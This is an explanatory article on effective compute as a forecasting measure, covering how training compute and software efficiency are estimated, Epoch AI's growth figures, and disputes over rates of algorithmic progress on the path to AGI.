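# Effective compute growth and the path from AGI to superintelligence

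## What effective compute means

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. Forecasters use it to compare models trained years apart and to project what later models will be able to do. Some also use it to estimate how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

AI models have improved partly because developers use more computation and partly because they have learned to get more out of it. Better methods, unlike computation, have no natural unit, so effective compute measures a better method by the extra computation that would produce the same improvement.

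### Computation and capability

The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters (the numbers stored in the network, often billions of them) to reduce its errors. The unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

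A language model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relies on this rule. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The largest training run as of 2023 used around 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, so the example model used about three OOMs less.

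More training compute gives better models, and the improvement is surprisingly regular. Researchers track it with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and with the central values that Epoch AI uses it reads:

L = L₀ + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and L₀ a floor that no amount of training removes. (The original uses E for this floor, which is unrelated to effective compute.) For the small model above, the two terms after L₀ add up to about 0.40. Increasing its training compute tenfold, with the increase split evenly between parameters and tokens, reduces that sum to 0.29, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.20. Each OOM removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss and requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

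Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, so forecasters tend to plot an index of capability against training compute instead, with compute measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and assume that the points lie near a straight line.

### The formula

Now suppose that someone finds a better training method. A given capability then takes less compute, and the whole line moves to the left. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates builds the definition on this picture:

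E = A × T

T is training compute in FLOP. A is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the training compute needed for a fixed capability since some reference date, when A = 1. E is effective compute, the training compute that would have been needed to get the same result with software from the reference date.

On a hypothetical index, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the old software scores 110. A new method reaches 110 with a fifth of the compute, so A = 5.

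| Case | Training compute (T) | Efficiency (A) | Effective compute (E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ | 110 |
| New software, a fifth of the compute | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 10²⁵ | 110 |
| New software, same compute | 10²⁵ | 5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 117 |
| New software, four times the compute | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 123 |

A developer can use a software gain to train an equally good model with less compute or a better model with the same compute. Frontier companies mostly want the better model, which is why forecasters treat a software gain as if it were additional compute.

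Because the factors multiply, their OOMs add. In the last line of the table, software contributes 0.70 OOM and extra compute 0.60, for a total of 1.30 OOMs, or a factor of 20. Growth rates combine the same way. Authors report the growth of effective compute as a yearly factor g, as log₁₀(g) OOMs a year, or as a doubling time of 12 × log(2) / log(g) months.

| Yearly factor | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) |
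|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 15× | 1.18 | 3.1 |

Doubling times are awkward to combine because they can't be added or multiplied directly. If training compute grew 3× a year (a doubling time of 7.6 months) and software efficiency grew 5× (5.2 months), effective compute would grow 15×, with a doubling time of 3.1 months. It is safer to convert doubling times to OOMs before combining them.

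The unit also depends on the reference date, so figures in "2020 FLOP" and "2023 FLOP" are not directly comparable. If software improved 3× a year in between, the figure for the same training run is 27 times larger in 2020 FLOP than in 2023 FLOP.

### Where the measure came from

The early measurements come from computer vision. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the FLOP needed to train a series of image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. This figure is somewhat sensitive to how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached nearly all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the gain would have been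 30 times if training had stopped there.

The result most relevant to forecasting comes from a part of the paper that Hernandez and Brown call more speculative than the rest. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". They define the term by how much more compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge computer, but rejected that definition because nobody could observe the answer.

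Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the same idea to forecast transformative AI (TAI). She used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Her main group of hypotheses gave medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She then projected when a developer could afford the training. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, according to Epoch AI's summary of her framework, and based this heavily on the AlexNet result. If the requirement is 10³² FLOP in 2020 and efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the requirement falls sixteenfold by 2030, to about 6 × 10³⁰. Equivalently, the requirement stays at 10³² and each FLOP in 2030 counts as sixteen 2020 FLOP.

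In a later report on the speed of AI progress, published by Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson states that the two descriptions are equivalent and defines effective compute as software times physical compute.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to the software term. She assumed efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while later estimates put the growth near 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

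Epoch AI made estimating software progress a regular line of research. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a given result in image classification halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. In 2023, Epoch AI released a forecasting model that treated "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP" as separate quantities. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the method to text and split effective compute into effective parameters and effective data, whose growth rates add up to that of effective compute.

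The term reached a wider public in 2024 through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The first essay in his series, *Situational Awareness: I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, told readers to "count the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) of effective compute and extrapolate to AGI by 2027. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice for a September seminar, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), used the essay's opening as its abstract. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, summarized the argument for general readers and put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at five orders of magnitude, within Aschenbrenner's own range of 4.5 to 6.

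Popular accounts also round more loosely. Aschenbrenner gives the rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's study as roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, but the study's halving time of nine months works out to 0.4. Both rates fall within the study's interval, but over the nine years in Aschenbrenner's chart the difference compounds to a factor of eight.

### What the definition takes for granted

The formula uses a single value for A, which only works if the old and new lines on the graph are parallel. If the new method also makes the line steeper, the gain depends on the compute budget, so A might be 5 at one budget and 50 at a larger one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports gains of this kind.

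A single A also requires a single scale of capability. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months in image classification and about every 6 months in one machine translation task, so software efficiency in 2019 had at least two values. The same problem affects what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", techniques that bring out abilities a trained model already has. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without such training. He says that having a model reason step by step is worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. Neither factor is a good guide to gains on the other task, and he concedes that such gains are hard to put on the common scale.

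Broad indices are the usual solution. The Gradient Updates essay suggests using either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or the logarithm of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A percentage score on one benchmark works poorly because it is capped at 100% and so cannot keep rising linearly.

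The formula also leaves out inference, the running of a finished model. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they cared more about which systems are possible than about what the systems cost to run. That was a natural choice for image classifiers, but it fits less well for models that do better when they think for longer. A 2021 study that Aschenbrenner cites found that in the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace one OOM of training compute. Two models with the same effective compute may therefore perform quite differently if one gets more time per question. Inference that takes less compute also lets a company run more copies of a model on the same chips, which E does not measure.

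The framework also assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up the present kind of system, as Davidson's report states openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's forecast because he expected a paradigm shift that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such shift as of 2026. But the objection shows a real limit of the definition. If the old software could not reach a capability on any realistic budget, the counterfactual yields what Hernandez and Brown call "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning".

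### The trouble with distilled models

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The standard early example is DistilBERT, which, according to Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Taken at face value, that is a software gain of more than 30×.

Most of that gain comes from how the compute is counted. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and distils it into a small one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only the small run gives A ≈ 33. Including the large run, without which the small model could not exist, brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and eliminates the gain. The same problem arises when a larger model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one.

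The factor also does not apply at the frontier. With A = 33, a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP should match an old-style run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no teacher of that size exists. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but leaves the best attainable model about as capable as before. For forecasting, it therefore counts as catch-up progress. Some studies of software progress try to exclude distilled models for this reason, though developers do not always disclose which models are distilled.

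### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of human experts, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Both definitions are loose, and forecasters who use effective compute each choose slightly different thresholds.

Cotra avoids the term AGI and instead defines a "transformative model" by its consequences, as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's 2023 model uses a similar idea of transformative AI, but its calculations require a number, so its main candidate is the ability to write scientific work that human judges could not tell from an expert's. Aschenbrenner uses AGI to mean a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends', particularly that of an AI researcher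 or engineer. He allows that robotics may take longer, and that law and medicine may be slow to adopt such systems.

Davidson's bar for AGI is the highest of these, since his AGI can readily perform all cognitive tasks. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he measures from an earlier point, AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess is that AGI requires 10,000 times (four OOMs) more effective compute than that.

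These differences can move a forecast by years. A system that could automate AI research but still failed at a fair share of other office work would count as AGI under Aschenbrenner's definition but not under Davidson's. Superintelligence is even harder to place on the scale, because forecasters can anchor AGI to human performance or to the computation in a human brain, but they have no such anchor for a system that exceeds both.

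## Measuring the growth of training compute

Training compute is the easier of the two factors in E = A × T to measure, because it is a physical quantity that can be calculated from a few facts about a training run. Those facts are public for many older models but scarce for closed models released since early 2025, so the past trend is much better established than the current one.

### Two ways to count a training run

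*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two methods. One counts the operations the model requires, and the other starts from the chips used and how long they ran.

The factor of 6 in the earlier rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. Some measuring tools count a multiplication and an addition done together as a single operation, which would halve the result. Epoch AI counts them as two because chip makers do so when stating a chip's peak speed.

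The hardware method uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI says 30–50% is typical for large training runs. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for a language model when the developer gives no figure.

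Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test case. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format assumed here. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and need 68 days to reach the total above. It would need 90 days at 30% and 54 days at 50%. The two methods therefore agree if the run took roughly two to three months.

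The number format is easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the same chip at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so using that speed for a 16-bit run would double the estimate.

The hardware formula can also be used to estimate the cost of a training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide the run's total FLOP by the FLOP one chip achieves in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rental price of a chip. At 35% utilisation, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 30 million chip-hours, which would cost $60 million at $2 an hour.

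### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. The compute of the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. A July 2026 summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year, which compounds over five years to a range of about 1,000× to 7,800×. Epoch AI also reports that training compute grew 4.4× a year across a broader series of AI models going back to 2010.

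The largest known training run in the July summary was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

Developers have reached these totals by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth among the top ten models and 48% among the top five, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. That leaves between a fifth and a quarter for faster chips. Utilisation seems to have improved by only about 1.1× a year, and Epoch AI left it out of the split because only 22 models had usable figures.

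These are shares of the OOMs, because the factors multiply. With total growth of 5× a year, they correspond to about twice as many chips each year, runs 1.7× as long and chips 1.4× to 1.5× as fast. But the split is rough. Epoch AI directly estimates that runs have grown 1.4× longer each year since 2020, which would account for only a fifth of the OOMs in 5× growth. Part of the mismatch may come from the different starting years. Longer runs may stop contributing around 2027, when Epoch AI expects runs to be so long that extending them further no longer makes economic sense.

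The growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5× a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×. By this calculation, about three quarters of the OOMs come from developers spending more. Performance per dollar improves in bursts. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecast based on either period alone would get the rate badly wrong.

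### Why recent figures are less reliable

For years, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times more training compute than the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most.

Most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training, where they learn to predict text, than in post-training, which is all the training after that. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In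 its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same amount of post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have enough time, or enough compute for experiments, to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and any further increase would make the overall run larger. Epoch AI therefore expected the older trend to return, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. Checking that prediction requires training compute figures, which have become hard to get.

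The 5× trend also tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was not clearly better than models from competing companies. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant a factor of 56. A forecaster who assumes that the best model of a given year is on the trend line will therefore attribute some of its ability to training compute it didn't use.

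For closed models, even a careful estimate leaves a wide range. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5's cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and its training time at 90 to 165 days. With utilisation of 30–50%, the hardware method gives a range of 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends, so the realistic range is narrower, but still wide compared with a year's growth in training compute.

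Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to count. A model may write many attempts at a problem and learn from only some of them. The factor of 6 covers the tokens it learns from, but writing each token, whether or not the model learns from it, takes about another 2 FLOP per parameter. Developers seldom publish how many tokens the model wrote. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only estimate the additional compute at between 1% and 30% of that used to train the underlying model. Utilisation is also lower and less certain than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but give 1–10% in their appendix.

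When Epoch AI fitted an earlier trend, it left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs that used most of their training compute to generate data by playing games. Including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Leaving them out was reasonable when such systems were exceptions, but leading language models now get part of their training in a similar way.

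Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025. The rate of 5× a year is therefore well supported for 2020 to 2024 but closer to an extrapolation for the newest closed models.

### What the chip totals add

Chips are harder to hide than training runs because their makers report revenue and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to count the chips sold. It converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

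Epoch AI publishes several growth rates that are easy to confuse:

| What is growing | Yearly factor | What the rate is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | Projecting the size of the biggest models |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | Judging how large a run one site could support |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | Estimating the compute available for all uses |
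| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Judging where the total is heading |
| OpenAI's total capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4× | Estimating what one laboratory has for research and customers |

The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record has doubled every seven months.

The growth rates most easily confused are those of total AI compute and quarterly chip sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total was growing about 3.3× a year. According to Epoch AI, sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for H100s, but have grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at 2.5×, the total's growth will gradually slow to the same rate. Sales may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

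The compute used in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year, while the world's supply of chips has grown 3.3× a year. Most of that gap comes from longer runs. Run length has grown 1.4× a year, and dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6× a year in the hardware behind a frontier run. The periods don't match exactly, but the largest runs seem to have taken a fairly stable share of the world's chips.

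### How much of the world's compute the laboratories use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
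| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is therefore 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concluded from slightly earlier estimates that they probably used less than half. The remaining chips run other companies' language models, recommender systems and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

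The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than the world total. These figures exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which might add about 25%.

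Anthropic's spending on compute may be growing faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports growth of 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI, and says Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The laboratories could train much larger models than those on record. If OpenAI had devoted all its capacity at the end of 2025 to a single run for 100 days, at 35% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The slow growth in the training compute of the best models was at least partly a choice about how to use the hardware, although no company would stop serving customers for such a run, and the chips are not all in one place.

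### Final runs, experiments and inference

Most of the compute that laboratories use for research and development does not go into the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The reports described the research figure as a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the 2024 amount $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion.

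It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released up to early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, at roughly $500 million. About a tenth of the research and development compute therefore went into final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The two-year assumption matters less, since using four years would raise the total to $7 billion and lower the share of final runs to about 7%.

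Denain and Wu checked whether this was unique to OpenAI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026, and enough was known about their models to estimate the final training runs.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
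| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and without it the share falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to settle the question, though final runs took well under half the money at each of them.

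The shares would be different if measured in FLOP instead of money, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs and idle time. If 10% of the money went to final runs, and they reached 35% utilisation while everything else reached 20%, final runs would account for about 16% of the operations.

This means that forecasts based on the compute of released models leave out most of what developers spend to create them. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less. The amount of experiment compute also affects whether AI systems could speed up AI research on their own.

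Inference has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute spending. According to Epoch AI, about three quarters of that spending went to research and development in 2024, but in 2025 it was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (60%) on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports.

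### Capacity for running AI agents

FLOP are a poorer measure of inference than of training. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters and a record of the preceding text from memory. Memory speed and the connections between chips can therefore limit the rate of output before arithmetic does. This is especially a problem for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because the preceding text can become very long.

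In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, according to its *AI chips* page. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year by this measure, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

If both rates held for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and arithmetic capacity about 7-fold. An estimate of how many AI workers the world's chips could run would then be too low by a factor of three if it were based on FLOP. But the 4.6× growth in agent capacity covers a single year on a new index, and memory and connections may not keep improving faster than arithmetic in the next generation of chips.

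## Estimating software progress from released models

Forecasters infer software efficiency, the A in E = A × T, from the training compute, capability and release date of many released models, because nobody can calculate it from a single training run. Most results suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, but the error bars across the studies that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

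Researchers use two main methods. The first is to choose a level of capability and track how the least compute used to reach it falls over time. The second is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date.

### Following a fixed level of capability

The first method starts with a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and the first model that reached it. The forecaster then looks for later models that reached the same level with less compute than any model before them, and plots their training compute in OOMs against their release dates. The slope of the line through those points is the rate of software progress. With only two models, the calculation is:

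yearly gain = (older model's compute / newer model's compute)^(12 / months between them)

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, was trained with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In September 2023, Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 66.3% with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed for a similar score therefore fell 2.3-fold in 18 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. This comparison comes from *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, whose author could find no other usable match for Chinchilla.

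Another pair of models gives a very different estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with a smaller Qwen3 model released seven and a half months later. The newer model was more capable and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies software progress of at least 47× a year.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b covers a longer period. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to OpenAI, training a larger model in the same release took 2.1 million H100-hours, and training gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth as many. At 40% utilisation, 210,000 H100-hours come to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the same as GPT-3.

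gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than the older model, though both used the same compute. To convert that gap into a compute gain, Epoch AI estimated how much compute an older kind of model would need to match gpt-oss-20b. It based the estimate on how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training. Dividing the estimate by the compute gpt-oss-20b used gives a total gain of about 40× to 4,000×, or 2× to 5× a year over five years.

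This comparison has errors in both directions. The later GPT models had better software as well as more compute, so the relationship overstates how much the extra compute helped, and the estimated software gain comes out too small. But gpt-oss-20b uses extra inference compute to reason before it answers, and OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model, both of which would make the estimated gain too large.

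### Fitting an equation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the second method. It starts from the formula for loss given earlier and lets each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

L = L₀ + P / (N × e^(gt))^α + Q / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g is the growth rate of parameter efficiency and h is the growth rate of data efficiency. The researchers chose the values that best fit more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. Adding g and h gives the growth rate of software efficiency.

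*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, which most people round to 3×. The interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to gains of 64× to 1.5× a year. This is the best-known estimate but now mostly of historical interest. The data end in 2023, and Anson Ho, the first author, told MIT CSAIL that the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which developers can tune their models.

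Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a broad measure of capability. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that took different tests are then comparable as long as enough other models link the tests. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then used a simple equation:

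C = k × ln(T) + b

C is capability, T is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Separating k from b is difficult because newer models usually have both more compute and better software. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of model in each family with the same algorithms and data, so any difference in capability within a family should come from compute.

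The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. Fixing k gives a value of b for each model. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 points a year. Better software therefore added as much capability each year as multiplying compute by about 6 (0.77 OOMs).

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Software progress (95% interval) |
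|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

If k is small, extra compute accounts for little of the improvement in capability, and the rest must be attributed to software. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value, and they trust that estimate less.

They also tried three other methods. Estimating k from all models at once gave only 2.7× a year at the capability frontier, but this is biased downwards because larger models also tend to have better software. A regression on compute and date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, but compute and date rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Following fixed levels of capability gave estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×.

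Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the time horizon rises with compute to the power of about 0.454, so that ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. In OOMs a year, software progress is then:

growth of A = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of T

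If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by 0.516 OOMs a year. With an exponent of 0.454, effective compute must then be growing by 0.516 / 0.454 = 1.14 OOMs a year. If training compute grows 4× a year (0.60 OOMs), software accounts for the other 0.54 OOMs, or 3.4×. With an exponent of 0.35, software would account for 7.4×.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress at 3.5× a year from their own data, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. They warn that two model families are a narrow basis for the exponent. All the Llama 3.1 models also trained on the same text, whereas developers normally increase the data when they scale up a model. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the loss formula, which made the points fit a straight line better.

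### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Estimates disagree partly because studies measure different things. Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better software, at a given amount of compute.

Scher estimated catch-up progress by applying the first method at twelve score levels. He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year. An average of the OOMs, weighted by how much he trusted each level, gave 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×.

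The higher figure depends heavily on one of the nine levels it covers. Rates for these levels range from about 9× to about 30,000× a year, and removing the highest lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25× but hardly changes the median. Taking other evidence into account, Scher settled on 20× a year for catch-up progress, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers have advantages that frontier developers lack. Followers can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, they already know that the capability is possible, and they sometimes know which methods worked.

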